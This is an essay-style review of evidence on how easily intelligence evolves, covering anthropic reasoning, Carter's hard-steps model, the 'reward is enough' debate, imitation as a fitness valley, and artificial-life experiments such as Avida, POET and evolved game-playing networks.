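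The choice of rule makes an enormous difference to estimates of how often intelligence evolves. Suppose you think it equally likely that intelligence evolves on half of all planets with life or on one in a million. Under the self-sampling assumption, with evolved intelligent beings as the group, your existence doesn't change these odds, because every member of the group comes from a planet where intelligence evolved. Under the self-indication assumption, the first possibility becomes 500,000 times as likely as the second, because it produces 500,000 times as many beings in your position.

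Both rules have awkward consequences. Under the self-indication assumption, if you give even a tiny probability to a universe with infinitely many people like you, you must be certain that you live in one. Under the self-sampling assumption, the answer depends on who belongs to the group. If the group includes only people who know they are in the first ten rooms, heads and tails stay equally likely, because the room number is no longer evidence about the coin.

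Shulman and Bostrom don't choose between the rules. They conclude that the self-indication assumption strongly supports the view that intelligence is fairly easy to evolve, while the self-sampling assumption requires looking at the details of Earth's history. They add that even under the self-indication assumption, the evidence doesn't favour the view that intelligence is extremely easy to evolve, because if it were, most civilisations would arise early in their planet's life, and ours didn't.

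### Why repeated evolution partly escapes the problem

Under the self-sampling assumption, the intelligence of octopuses and crows is the same kind of evidence as echolocation. If it initially seems equally plausible that octopus-like intelligence evolves on one per cent or on all of the planets that produce a civilisation, finding octopuses on Earth makes the second possibility 100 times as likely as the first.

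This evidence doesn't cover the whole path to human intelligence. Shulman and Bostrom note that humans, crows and octopuses inherited nerve cells from a common ancestor, and that those cells could have arisen through extraordinary luck. Even traits that seem to have evolved separately can depend on shared parts. Eyes in very different animals use proteins from the same family and some of the same control genes, all inherited from a common ancestor. The asteroid impact that wiped out most of the dinosaurs may also be shared luck, since it opened new niches to both mammals and the surviving birds.

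In *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?*, Shulman gives three interpretations of the animal evidence. The first is that human-level intelligence evolves fairly easily once there are animals like our wormlike ancestor. The second is that crow-level intelligence evolves easily but going further is very hard. The third is that the ancestor's nervous system happened to be unusually easy to extend, so crows and octopuses benefited from the same luck as we did. Studying living animals can weaken the second interpretation if it shows that the gap between them and us is small, but the third will be difficult to test without life from another planet.

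The absence of a second human-level species is also weaker evidence that such intelligence is hard to evolve than it seems. Humans have occupied the niche of dominant tool-user and caused many extinctions, perhaps including that of the Neanderthals. If the first technological species usually prevents a second, most civilisations will be alone on their planet even where intelligence evolves easily. However, this cannot explain why no species reached our level in the hundreds of millions of years before humans existed.

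### Carter's hard steps

The physicist Brandon Carter proposed in 1983 that the timing of our arrival is evidence of how rarely intelligence evolves. Humans appeared about 4.5 billion years after Earth formed, roughly halfway through the Sun's expected life of ten billion years. Carter saw no reason why the time intelligence usually takes to evolve should be close to a star's lifetime. If it usually took much less time, we should expect to find ourselves on a younger planet. If it usually took much more, it would evolve in time on only a few lucky planets, and often fairly late on those. He concluded that intelligence usually takes far longer to evolve than a star lasts, so it must be rare.

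In Carter's model, intelligence requires several hard steps in a fixed order. A step is hard if, even after its preconditions are met, it would take longer on average than the planet stays habitable. Easy steps happen fast enough that the model can ignore them.

Suppose that a planet is habitable for a period *T* and that *n* hard steps all happen within it. A rare event is about equally likely to happen at any moment, so on the lucky planets the steps are like *n* points dropped at random on a line of length *T*. The points divide the line into *n* + 1 gaps, which have the same length on average, including the one after the last step. The expected time left is therefore

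*T* / (*n* + 1).

By most current estimates, Earth will become too hot, or its air too poor in carbon dioxide, for complex life in roughly a billion years, long before the Sun dies. If *T* is 5.5 billion years and one billion are left, *n* + 1 is 5.5, so there were four or five hard steps. Carter first assumed that Earth would stay habitable for ten billion years and estimated one or two hard steps. He raised the number in *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007).

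The formula doesn't depend on how hard each step was. Shulman and Bostrom explain this with an example from the economist Robin Hanson, in which people have one hour to pick five locks by trial and error, and we hear only about those who succeed. On average, the locks would take 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours. In one successful attempt, they took about 0.005, 0.09, 0.25, 0.28 and 0.32 hours. The two easy locks took clearly less time, but nobody could tell from the times which of the other three was the hardest. Even a lock with an average time of a million years would take about a quarter of an hour in the successful attempts.

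This undermines Sagan's argument in the debate that life begins easily because it appeared soon after asteroids stopped battering the young Earth. Lineweaver describes similar reasoning in Inference's *A Lonely Universe*, and in 2002 he and Tamara Davis argued that how quickly life began on Earth lets us estimate how probable it is elsewhere. But if five hard steps all happened within 5.5 billion years, the first would happen after about 0.9 billion years on average, even if it were almost impossible. The oldest purported chemical traces of life date from about 0.8 billion years after Earth formed.

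The timing constrains the number of hard steps less than the formula suggests. In the model, the likelihood that the last step happens at time *t* is proportional to *n*(*t*/*T*)<sup>*n*−1</sup>. With *t* at 4.5 billion years, five steps fit best, but only about 2.2 times as well as one step. They fit about five times as well as twenty. So we can fairly confidently rule out dozens of hard steps, but we can't rule out there being only one. Published estimates range from roughly two to ten, according to a letter in Inference.

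Even so, the model limits which stages could have depended on luck. Shulman and Bostrom infer that at most one hard step has occurred in the six million years since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees, because hard steps should usually be hundreds of millions of years apart. Luck also can't have sped up every stage in the evolution of brains, since that would have required many hard steps. Most of that development must have come from ordinary evolution, though one breakthrough, such as language, might still have been extremely unlikely.

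### Were the steps really hard?

The most popular candidates for hard steps are the origin of life, oxygen-producing photosynthesis, cells with nuclei, multicellular animals, and *Homo sapiens*. Researchers chose them largely because each seems to have happened only once. *Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution* (2026) focuses on the genetic code and symbolic language, which are close to Carter's original pair, the genetic code and a final breakthrough in the brain.

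Mills and colleagues argue that none of the five was necessarily hard. A trait that evolved several times can look unique if all but one of the lineages that had it died out without leaving recognisable fossils. For example, the ancestor of plants and many algae acquired its light-harvesting structures more than a billion years ago by taking in a bacterium. An amoeba called *Paulinella* did the same thing independently about 100 million years ago, and biologists know of only three photosynthetic species in its group. If those species had lived a billion years ago and died out, we would probably not know about them.

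An easy step may also happen only once because the first lineage to take it stops others from following. Once one kind of life had spread across the planet, it may have eaten or outcompeted any newcomers. Photosynthesis also added oxygen to the air, and the chemistry of life's origin probably needed air without it.

Mills and colleagues attribute our late arrival to slow changes in Earth's environment, especially the rise of oxygen. People can't live permanently where the air has much less than 53 to 59 per cent of today's oxygen, and the atmosphere reached that level reliably only about 400 million years ago. By this measure, Earth has been habitable for humans for only the last nine per cent of its history. If photosynthesis made the rise of oxygen almost inevitable, our late arrival doesn't imply that any step was unlikely. Mills and colleagues offer a testable alternative to Carter's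 model but don't claim to have disproved it.

For humans, however, oxygen explains only part of the delay. Andrew Watson, who defends a revised version of Carter's model in *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions*, sees no fundamental reason why a technological species could not have evolved at any time in the last 500 million years. If such a species took 50 million years to appear on average once there was enough oxygen, the chance of waiting at least 400 million years would be about one in 3,000. Defenders of the oxygen explanation could reply that intelligence also had to wait for other things, such as warm-blooded animals or richer food on land, but they would need to show that these were bound to appear too.

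Watson agrees that slow changes in the environment matter and adds them to the model. If each step starts a change that must finish before the next step can happen, and the total waiting time is *Δ*, the expected time of the last step becomes (*nT* + *Δ*)/(*n* + 1). For humans arriving 80 per cent of the way through a habitable period of 5.7 billion years, the original model gives four steps, while adding 1.5 billion years of waiting gives between two and three. Watson counts the origin of humans as one of the steps, and thinks the others were probably oxygen-producing photosynthesis and cells with a nucleus.

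In *Life Without Hard Steps?* (2025), Hanson objected to the paper by Mills and colleagues. He accepts that each step might have waited for the right conditions, but he thinks Mills and colleagues have not explained why the steps are spread fairly evenly through Earth's history, or why the time left is about as long as the typical gap between steps. He says this would be a remarkable coincidence if there were no hard steps.

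The even spacing is weaker evidence than Hanson suggests. Mills and colleagues calculate that the longest of the four gaps between the five candidates is only two to three times as long as the shortest. The hard-steps model predicts gaps that are equal on average but vary a great deal individually. Under the model, the longest gap would be at most three times as long as the shortest only about one time in ten, so the real gaps are, if anything, more even than expected. Some researchers also required even spacing when they chose their candidates, which would partly explain the pattern.

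Hanson also objects that the universe looks empty. He estimates that civilisations visible from far away appear about once per million galaxies. If every step up to our level were easy, we would need another explanation for why we don't see any, such as that planets rarely start out with the right size and composition, or that civilisations almost never spread between the stars. Mills and colleagues reply that the search has covered only a tiny part of the sky and of the possible signals, so the lack of detections needs no special explanation yet. Their reply accounts well for the lack of radio signals, but less well for the lack of civilisations that would have transformed whole galaxies, which should be easier to notice.

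Telescopes may settle part of the disagreement. If Watson is right, astronomers will almost never find a planet whose air contains a lot of oxygen made by living things. Mills and colleagues expect such planets to be common among those that resemble Earth and are old enough. But Earth had animals and plenty of oxygen for hundreds of millions of years before any species could speak, so finding many oxygen-rich planets would not show how often a species that can speak evolves.

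## Whether intelligence is needed to find the environment that rewards it

Speech appeared long after the air became breathable, which suggests that human-like intelligence required something besides a habitable planet, perhaps only luck. It may have required an environment in which reasoning and language raise an animal's fitness, but attempts to describe or build such an environment tend to be circular. If intelligence means whatever succeeds in the right environment, the claim that this environment produces intelligence is trivial. An engineer may have to understand intelligence before building a world that rewards it. And in an evolving lineage, reasoning and speech may be of little use until others can reason and speak too.

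### Reward and the definition of intelligence

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to collect more reward, which is a number it receives from its environment. Silver and colleagues propose that a simple reward in a rich environment is enough to produce most or all of the abilities we associate with intelligence. For example, a squirrel whose only goal is to avoid hunger has to recognise good nuts, remember where it buried them and bluff rivals who might steal them, so a single goal gives rise to perception, memory and social skill. Reproductive success is one possible reward, so natural selection is a special case of the proposal.

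Even an odd reward might be enough to produce general intelligence. Suppose an agent earns a point for every round pebble it collects. To earn as many points as possible, it may need to learn how tides move pebbles, persuade people to help, invent tools or found a company.

Roitblat argues in his TechTalks essay that Silver and colleagues' explanation of intelligence is circular. They describe intelligence as the ability to achieve goals, measure the achievement of goals by reward, and then explain intelligence as the pursuit of reward. Roitblat compares this to telling someone who wants to be wealthy that it is enough to accumulate a lot of money. Similarly, a student in a play by Molière explains that opium puts people to sleep because it has a sleep-inducing power, which only gives the effect another name.

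Silver and colleagues say that if success in an environment demands certain abilities, anything that maximises reward there must have them. That is true by definition, but it doesn't establish which environments demand general intelligence. They set that question aside because they expect intelligence to emerge in some form whatever the details. But they also count an agent's body as part of its environment, so a tick and a hiker in the same meadow are in different environments, and the tick does well in its own without reasoning.

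The rest of the proposal is an empirical claim that a learner rewarded for one thing will acquire abilities that nobody rewarded separately. The program AlphaZero was rewarded only for the results of its Go games, but it still learned openings and how to balance territory against influence. The claim isn't circular, because we can judge a player's openings without knowing how many games they have won. More generally, we avoid circularity if we measure intelligence by something other than the reward, such as performance on new problems from outside the environment.

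Roitblat also argues that "Rewards select among available alternatives but they cannot create those alternatives." AlphaZero's designers gave it the rules, a format for board positions, a set of possible moves and a method for searching through sequences of moves. It did not have to discover that it was playing a game, that players take turns or that it couldn't pile up the stones. Similarly, a mouse in a cave doesn't learn to fly and use sonar like a bat.

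In evolution, mutation supplies the alternatives, as Roitblat acknowledges. But selection affects what mutation can supply next, because only the survivors have offspring. An eight-letter password has about 209 billion possibilities, so guessing it would take about 104 billion tries on average. If a light came on whenever you had a letter right, you could find the letters one at a time in about 108 tries. Selection can likewise reach very unlikely combinations, but only if the environment rewards partial success.

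The pebble example leaves out how a learner would reach intelligence. Founding a company might well bring in the most pebbles, but a pebble-collecting crab gains nothing from a hundredth of the ability to found one. An environment can reward intelligence most and still contain no path of small improvements to it. Silver and colleagues allow for this, since they don't guarantee how much experience a learner needs and note that learning will fail in some artificial environments.

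### Building a world that demands intelligence

An engineer who wants intelligence to evolve in a computer has to choose an environment that rewards it more than any simpler strategy. Suppose the engineer wants programs to evolve arithmetic, and feeds them only if they can tell whether the sum of two displayed numbers is odd or even. If the numbers run from 1 to 20, there are only 400 pairs, and a program can store all the answers. If they run to a million, there are a trillion pairs, but a program can still avoid addition by storing the answers for the 100 possible pairs of last digits. The engineer can block this shortcut by asking for the sum itself, but only after noticing it.

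Shortcuts around arithmetic are easy to block because we understand arithmetic completely. Nobody has a list of the shortcuts around general intelligence, and selection is good at finding shortcuts, as Hintze's barely trained mutant and Tierra's parasites showed.

A designer can also make the opposite mistake of building the answer into the environment. Behaviourist psychologists drew general conclusions about learning from rats trained to press levers and pigeons trained to peck at lit keys. Roitblat points out that pigeons will peck at a lit key in a dark box even without a reward, so the choice of task accounted for some of the result. In 1986 David Rumelhart and James McClelland published a neural network that learned the past tenses of English verbs. Joel Lachter and Thomas Bever showed that the network's representation of sounds already contained the information needed for the task.

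None of this counts against the idea that intelligence evolved in nature, where nobody chose the environment. A designer can also sometimes reward an ability they lack. For example, anyone who can multiply can reward programs for finding the two large primes that multiply to a given number, which is far harder than multiplying. But that rewards only one skill. To reward general ability, the designer has to know how varied the problems must be before a collection of special skills is no longer enough.

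### Skills that pay only when others have them

Natural lineages can fail to improve even though nobody has to design their world. Better senses, for example, were worth having for Turner and colleagues' simulated jellyfish only once their existing senses were fairly good. The problem is worse for skills that depend on other individuals. *Why Culture is Common, but Cultural Evolution is Rare* (Boyd and Richerson, 1996) examines it for imitation.

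Many animals have traditions. Boyd and Richerson cite a review that found 97 examples in foraging alone, in animals from baboons to fish. Young rats, for instance, come to prefer foods they have smelled on the fur of other rats. But any rat could have discovered these foods on its own. Improvements build up over generations only if the young can copy the details of what they see.

Suppose a group of early humans spends its time near good stones, and each youngster discovers separately how to strike off a sharp flake. Any better technique is lost when its inventor dies, because everyone else starts from scratch. Being clever and living in a group do not guarantee that an animal can imitate. Capuchin monkeys are clever, sociable and use tools, but they did not learn by imitation in the experiments that Boyd and Richerson cite.

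To explain why such a useful ability is rare, they compare two types of learner. An individual learner acquires a useful skill with probability *δ*. An imitator watches one random member of the previous generation, copies the skill if that individual has it, and otherwise tries to learn it alone. With probability *γ*, the environment changes between generations and the old skill becomes useless. If the skill is worth *D* and takes the same effort to learn either way, the benefit of being able to imitate is

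*π*(1 − *γ*)(1 − *δ*)*D*,

where *π* is the chance that the individual being watched had the skill. Imitation spreads only if this benefit is greater than *K*, the cost of the mental equipment for it.

Suppose the skill adds 10 to fitness, one learner in 20 discovers it alone, and the environment changes once in 100 generations. The first imitator lives among individual learners, so *π* is 0.05 and the benefit of imitating is only about 0.47. Once everyone imitates, each generation adds its own few discoveries to those it inherited, so on average about 84 per cent have the skill and the benefit is about 7.9. If the equipment for imitation lowers fitness by 2, selection favours imitation where everyone imitates, but imitation can't spread in a population without it. Boyd and Richerson call this an "adaptive valley".

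Imitation starts more easily when the skill is easier to discover. If half of the learners discover it on their own, the first imitator gains about 2.5, which is more than the penalty of 2. But imitation then adds less in the long run, because many individuals would have learned the skill anyway.

*The Cultural Brain Hypothesis* describes computer simulations in which brain size also evolves, and larger brains are a greater burden. Each run lasted 200,000 generations, equivalent to five to six million years of human evolution. Whether knowledge grew beyond what an individual could invent depended mainly on the share of another individual's knowledge that a learner picked up. A share above 85 per cent was enough under a wide range of conditions if the ancestors already learned from one another, but it had to be almost 100 per cent if they mainly learned alone. The real threshold may be lower,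 because the rules put social learners at a slight disadvantage: they sometimes missed a second chance to learn.

Speech has a similar problem, because a speaker needs a listener. Boyd and Richerson describe models by the geneticist Marcus Feldman and his co-workers in which passing on a behaviour requires one genetic change in the demonstrator and another in the learner, and neither change helps without the other.

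Evolution can cross such a valley in several ways. Boyd and Richerson suggest that imitation began as a by-product of the ability to understand that others have their own beliefs and goals. This ability may have evolved because it helped our ancestors predict rivals, and it would also have helped them understand what others were doing and copy it.

A slightly harmful trait can also spread through a small group by luck. By a standard formula in population genetics, a new trait that reduces the number of offspring by one per cent has about one chance in 300 of taking over an isolated group of 100, but only about one in 24 billion in a group of 1,000. Imitation becomes an advantage once it is common, so if it spread this way, it would be likely to stay.

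The fitness valley may also be shallower than it seemed in 1996. In 2024, separate teams reported that some bumblebees and chimpanzees learned from trained companions to open puzzle boxes that none had opened without such help.

### Small steps that pay

Evolution can escape these circles if each small part of an ability is useful when it appears. Lenski, Ofria and colleagues tested this idea in *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (2003) using Avida, a system in which self-copying programs compete for processor time, much as in Tierra. Programs received extra time for performing any of nine logical operations on binary numbers. The hardest, EQU, compares two 32-bit numbers and outputs a 1 wherever their digits match and a 0 wherever they differ. The two easiest operations doubled a program's processor time, and EQU multiplied it by 32. The ancestral program had 50 instructions and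 could copy itself but not perform any of the operations.

EQU evolved in 23 of 50 populations. Another 50 populations were rewarded only for EQU, and none of them evolved it. They tried more programs, about 21.5 million each compared with 12.2 million, because their programs were shorter and reproduced faster. Both numbers are tiny next to the 5.6 × 10<sup>70</sup> possible programs of the ancestor's length, so random search had essentially no chance of finding EQU.

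No particular intermediate step was essential. Lenski and his team ran 360 more populations in 36 environments, each of which offered no reward for one or two of the simpler operations. EQU evolved in 124 of these populations, including at least one in every environment.

In one successful population, the first program that could perform EQU had 60 instructions, and removing any one of 35 of them destroyed the ability. A single mutation gave the program this ability, but most of the other necessary instructions were already in place, and 22 of the 35 were also needed for simpler operations.

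The mutation just before the one that produced EQU destroyed a simpler operation and cut fitness by more than half, and only two programs ever carried it. But when the researchers reversed it, EQU stopped working. So a lineage can evolve a complex ability through a harmful mutation, if it survives long enough to gain the next beneficial one.

Lenski and colleagues expected some readers to complain that they had rigged the experiment by choosing an ability, EQU, that could be built from simpler useful ones. They replied that evolutionary theory requires this. Their reply is a good defense of Darwin's explanation of complex organs, but it means we can't learn from the experiment whether general intelligence can be built in the same way. The researchers knew that every operation could be made from one basic instruction, and they set the rewards by how many copies of that instruction each operation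 needed. Nobody can break abstract reasoning down into steps like this. EQU is also a fixed operation that a 19-instruction program can perform, and it doesn't help with new kinds of problem.

### Opponents as a source of new problems

In Avida, a person had to write the list of rewards. *Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction* (Leibo, Hughes and colleagues, 2019) calls the difficulty of inventing enough interesting environments "the problem problem". It illustrates this with a solitary game in which the player puts black stones on a 19-by-19 grid to surround as much territory as possible. The best solution is to line the edges, and a player who knows that has nothing left to learn. If a second player adds a white stone after each black one, the game becomes Go, which has occupied people for thousands of years.

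Leibo and colleagues think life solved the problem problem in a similar way, because each species' innovations change the environment of others, as photosynthesis did by adding oxygen to the air. *Enhanced POET* (2020) gives the example of tree leaves, an opportunity that both giraffes and caterpillars evolved to use.

Cooperation creates new problems too. If people share a lake, each gains by catching more fish, but if everyone does, few fish are left. The group can prevent this by punishing anyone who takes too many, but each member would rather leave the punishing to others. If the group appoints guards, someone has to check that they do the job.

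These challenges don't always produce new strategies, because rivals can cycle through the same few, as in rock, paper, scissors. Programs that train by playing against themselves can get stuck in the same way if they lose the ability to beat their earlier versions, so programmers usually train them against many varied past opponents. Leibo and colleagues suggest that humans escaped such cycles through their exceptionally long cultural memory. But such a memory depends on social learning, which has its own start-up problem.

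A simpler kind of memory can be enough. In *Coevolution Drives the Emergence of Complex Traits and Promotes Evolvability* (2014), Zaman, Meyer and colleagues added parasites to Avida and gave no extra reward for harder operations. A parasite could infect a host only if both performed at least one of the same operations, and it then took 80 per cent of the host's processor time. EQU evolved in 17 of 50 populations with parasites and in none of 50 without them. Complexity rose a little even without parasites, as expected from Gould's drunkard's walk.

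The parasites became able to perform four or five operations each and could still infect hosts of types that had become rare. This kept the hosts from escaping by switching back and forth between two easy operations, so their best escape was a new operation, which was usually harder. When the researchers kept only one type of host and one type of parasite at each step, the parasites gained little from staying able to infect old hosts, and complexity rose no higher than it did without parasites.

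Zaman and colleagues also replayed the changing mix of parasites from an earlier run, so that the hosts faced new parasites that did not react to them. The hosts became more complex than they did without parasites, but less complex than they did with parasites that evolved in response.

This is stronger evidence than the original experiment gave that competition can replace a designer's rewards. But the system still allowed only nine operations. Most hosts performed just one operation at a time, so they specialized in harder tasks, while the parasites became generalists.

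### Programs that invent their own problems

*Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2019) argues that competition at a fixed task such as Go will never produce an intelligence that writes poetry and invents mathematics, because the rest of the environment never changes. The POET program creates new environments along with agents that learn to cope with them. Each environment is a two-dimensional obstacle course, and each agent is a neural network that controls a two-legged walker. POET alters existing courses to make new ones with gaps, stumps and rough ground, and keeps those that look challenging but learnable. It trains each walker on its own course and from time to time tests it on others.

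POET solved courses that walkers couldn't master by training from scratch or by practising on a series of courses that became steadily more like the target course. Moving walkers between courses was essential. On one flat course, for example, the walker learned to drag itself along on one knee. A copy of it moved to a course with stumps, where it had to stand up to get over them. When the copy returned to the flat course, it walked better than the original. A person planning how to teach walking on flat ground might not have thought to include stumps.

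So a designer doesn't need to know the intermediate steps in advance, but still chooses what the world can contain. When the world consisted of gaps, stumps and rough ground, the agents learned only to walk.

Jeff Clune, who worked on POET, made it part of a larger plan in *AI-GAs* (2019), which proposes algorithms that would produce general AI by learning how to build neural networks, how to train them and which environments to train them in. He considers the environments the hardest and least studied part. His main evidence that the plan can work is that evolution produced the human mind from simple replicators, though he grants that this took an enormous amount of computation. Evolution therefore shows that such a process is possible, but not that it would succeed with a practical amount of computation. Clune also hopes we could learn from these algorithms which conditions intelligence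 needs and how often general intelligence follows from narrower kinds.

Other researchers treat inventing problems as a game between two players. *DiscoGen* (2026) describes unsupervised environment design, in which one player proposes tasks and the other, the student, learns to solve them. The proposer can judge which tasks are worth setting by their regret, the gap between the best possible score on a task and the student's score. If the best possible score on a maze is 10 and the student gets 4, the regret is 6. Regret is zero on an impossible maze, because nobody can do better than the student, and on a maze the student has mastered. A proposer that looks for high regret therefore ends up with mazes that are hard for the student but solvable.

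Choosing a learner's problems by their exact regret is a precise case of the designer's circle. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) points out that calculating exact regret requires knowing the optimal way to do the task, so the designer would already need a perfect solver.

Researchers therefore use substitutes. One is to treat the student's best score so far as the best possible score. Another is to favour tasks with high learnability, defined as *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability that the student succeeds. Learnability is highest when *p* is one half and zero when the student always or never succeeds. These methods don't require a better solver, but they tend to identify a good problem only after the student has begun to succeed at it.

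A task can also be of the right difficulty and still be pointless, such as memorising arbitrary lists. Several recent systems use foundation models, large AI models trained on huge amounts of mostly human-made material, to judge which tasks are worthwhile. *SPADE* (2026) describes OMNI, a system that uses such a model to pick tasks that are interesting as well as learnable. Its successor, OMNI-EPIC, also uses a model to write each environment as a program. SIMA 2, an agent for three-dimensional virtual worlds that Google DeepMind presented in 2025, uses foundation models to set its own tasks and rewards. It has learned new skills in worlds it had not seen before, including some that another AI system generated.

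These methods may be a good way to train AI, but they are weak evidence about what selection can do by itself, because a foundation model's judgments of what is interesting draw on human intelligence, largely through things people have written. *SPADE* doesn't use a fixed judge of interest. It trains its environment designer by reinforcement learning, with a version of regret that relies on hints. But the designer writes its environments as programs, and it presumably learned to program from code that people wrote.

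### When the circle is vicious

The circle traps a lineage if an ability reduces fitness on balance until it is common or complete, and no by-product or lucky accident gets the lineage past that stage. Our ancestors either never met such a barrier or got past it. Because of the observer selection effect, their success is only weak evidence of how often other lineages get stuck.

Capuchins might be separated from the benefits of imitation by a fitness valley that our ancestors happened to cross, or they might have no use for imitation. In the first case, but not the second, a group of capuchins in which imitation was already common should do better than its neighbours over many generations. Nobody knows how to give a whole group of capuchins the ability to imitate, but researchers could look for species in which the ability is at an early stage and measure whether it already helps.

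Experiments in artificial worlds have a different weakness, since the designer may supply what the experiment is supposed to explain. Avida's parasites and POET's obstacle courses largely avoid this, because the programs became more capable without anyone planning the steps. But their worlds had room for only a few kinds of problem. Systems that use foundation models can draw on far more kinds, but only because people have already thought about them. None of these systems has a growing supply of new kinds of problem without borrowing human intelligence, so it remains unproved that selection in a computer could produce general intelligence from simple replicators without that help.

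## What artificial worlds with no goal but survival have produced

Avida rewarded programs for performing logic operations, and POET trained walkers to cross obstacle courses, so in both cases people had decided what counted as success. Other researchers have built artificial worlds in which programs live, reproduce and die, and nobody scores them.

### Games where losing means death

Schmidgall and Hays took Atari games and robot-control tasks that other researchers use to train AI with rewards, and replaced the rewards with conditions for dying. In their version of Pong, for example, an organism dies if the ball gets past its paddle.

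Each organism is a network with 32 hidden neurons that occupies one cell in a row. At every time step it has some chance of copying itself, with random changes, into a neighbouring cell if that cell is empty. Schmidgall and Hays wrote the copying mechanism, so it can't evolve. As long as there is room, an organism's expected number of offspring is the chance of copying per step times the number of steps it lives. If the chance were one in 500, an organism that lived 100 steps would leave 0.2 offspring on average, and one that lived 1,500 steps would leave three.

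The simplest task was to balance a pole on a moving cart, in a row of 32 cells. The first 200 organisms lasted about 100 steps on average before their poles fell. Around the 225th organism, the average jumped to 1,500 steps, and after the 300th an organism appeared that never dropped its pole. Its descendants filled the row, and no organism died again. Evolution then stopped because each new copy needs an empty cell.

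In the Atari games, the organisms evolved ways to stay alive that the games' designers had not intended. The computer opponent in Pong follows fixed rules, and the organisms evolved to keep their paddle in a spot where the opponent always returned the ball, so the game never ended. In Space Invaders, destroying the last alien ends the game and the organism's life, so the organisms shot every alien but one and then dodged its fire. In a version of Boxing in which a single punch from the opponent was fatal, they stood in a corner and punched continually. The opponent kept walking into the punches and backing off, and never threw a punch itself.

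A second version of Boxing shows why survival is a poor test of intelligence. An organism died if its opponent got ahead on points, and the match ended after two minutes or when either boxer reached 100 points. Fast winners spread at first because they outlived the boxers who fell behind. But once the organisms were good at boxing, more skill lowered their fitness, because a boxer who reaches 100 points in one minute has only half as many chances to reproduce as one who stays narrowly ahead for two. Restrained boxers eventually replaced the strong ones.

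No organism thought of parking the paddle, though we might call a person who did ingenious. The networks didn't learn during their lives, so the position came from random changes that later organisms inherited. The trick would also fail against an opponent that moved differently, so it isn't intelligence in Legg and Hutter's sense.

Schmidgall and Hays found fewer such tricks when they gave the organisms a metabolism, which made them starve unless they regularly did something useful. In the tank game BattleZone, organisms without hunger drove around aimlessly and avoided other tanks, since the game gets harder as tanks are destroyed. When the organisms could relieve their hunger only by destroying tanks, they destroyed a median of 102 before losing their five lives, comparable to many of the best results then on record. This took about a day on a single processor core.

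Some agents survived by using tricks. For example, a robot arm that had to touch a target to get energy whirled in circles, stretching and folding to sweep over every place the target could be. It began to reach for the target slowly and precisely only when movement itself used energy.

Hunger makes the behaviour more useful because the designer decides how organisms get food. If an organism can eat only by destroying tanks, food is a score for destroying tanks. The experiments are still good evidence that life and death can take the place of a reward, with very small networks and little computing. They are weak evidence about general ability, because each population evolved for one game against an opponent that never changed.

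Luck also limited what could evolve. In a walking task with random variation in the movements, good walkers often died by accident before reproducing, and the population sometimes went extinct. The population became stable when Schmidgall and Hays let only about one offspring in ten mutate and let copies land in any cell.

### Foragers by the tens of thousands

An arms race can start only if the opponents also change, as other evolving organisms do. In *The Emergence of Complex Behavior in Large-Scale Ecological Environments*, Bejjani, Van Amburg and colleagues (2025) put populations into one world, a grid of up to 1,024 by 1,024 cells with land and water. The largest populations exceeded 60,000 agents.

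Agents need water, energy and biomass, the material their bodies are made of. The total amount of biomass never changes. To reproduce, an agent must eat enough to supply a second body, and when it dies, it drops everything it carried where it stood. Agents also age, and in some experiments they can kill the agents in front of them and eat the remains.

Each agent has a network of roughly 10,000 to 25,000 parameters, the numbers that determine how it responds to its senses. A child inherits its parent's parameters with small random changes. The agents can't learn, and they have no memory of what they sensed a moment ago.

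The clearest result came from a beach with the sea on one side. Agents on land died of thirst within 5,000 steps, while those in the water multiplied. Some of the agents in the water wandered ashore, couldn't find their way back and died, which gradually moved the biomass from the sea to the land. In a typical run where agents had no compass, the population starved and died out after about 185,000 steps.

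Agents with a compass, which let them sense the direction they were facing, did much better. In one run, after about 150,000 steps, some of them began walking inland to eat the biomass and returning to the sea to drink, which Bejjani and colleagues call "mining". These agents cleared the beach by step 200,000, and the population lasted the full two million steps. Mining appeared in 17 of 20 runs with a compass, including all 12 in worlds at least 256 cells wide, but in only one of 20 without it.

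Larger worlds made mining more reliable. To test whether this was only because a large world contains many small ones, each with its own chance of success, Bejjani and colleagues divided the same total area and number of agents into worlds of different sizes. Mining evolved in all four worlds that were 512 cells wide and in 15 of the 16 that were 256 cells wide, but it was unreliable in the 64 that were 128 cells wide, where many populations died out.

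A large world therefore has advantages that many small ones lack. A large population is less likely to die out through a run of bad luck, and extinction is permanent. It also produces more mutants. A successful type takes longer to spread across a large world, so other types have more time to improve before it replaces them.

Predation depended more on whether agents could see than on the size of their world. In an ocean world 512 cells wide, agents that could see the 7-by-7 patch of cells around them attacked about a third as often as blind agents, but killed 0.75 others per attack, compared with 0.38. Their populations were more than twice as large, because they also found food with less searching. Larger worlds mainly made populations steadier. There is no sign that they made sighted agents better hunters, since those agents killed between 0.73 and 0.78 others per attack in every size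 of world.

Mining probably takes only a few fixed responses, though it sounds like planning. An agent that can sense how much water it is carrying can head for the sea whenever its water runs low, without remembering how far it has walked. Mining evolved in every run on an island and on an isthmus, where walking due east or due west always leads to water, but in only two of four runs around a lake. Bejjani and colleagues suggest that this is because no rule that simple works around a lake.

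Agents in this world also had little use for more intelligence. On a beach 256 cells wide, networks with 61,000 parameters did about as well as those with 22,000 or 9,000. Agents that saw a 9-by-9 patch did no better than those that saw a 7-by-7 one, perhaps because an agent without memory gains little from distant details.

### Programs that began as noise

Bejjani's agents could reproduce from the start. In *Computational Life* (2024), Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues tried to get reproduction to emerge. They filled a "soup" with random 64-byte strings, which they treated as programs in a tiny programming language. The computer repeatedly picked two strings, joined them, ran the result as one program, cut it in half and put the halves back. While running, a program could change its own code and its partner's.

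For a long time, hardly anything happened. Then a program appeared that copied itself over its partners, and its copies filled the soup. Such takeovers occurred within 16,000 rounds in 40 per cent of 1,000 runs. They never occurred in SUBLEQ, a language with only one instruction, even though a self-copying program can be written in it. So the ability to compute doesn't guarantee that replicators will appear in a reasonable time.

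This is the purest of these experiments because the strings had no task and no score. But the experimenters supplied the computer that ran the programs, much as Spiegelman supplied the enzyme that copied his RNA. *Computational Life* also does not settle how much complexity can develop once copying has begun.

Two years later, part of the same Google team (Knierim, Versari and colleagues, 2026, in *BFF*) examined what the interactions between programs had contributed. They used a new test that runs a program next to random noise several times in a row and checks whether it still produces working copies. The test detects a self-copying program as soon as it appears, even if it dies out before taking over.

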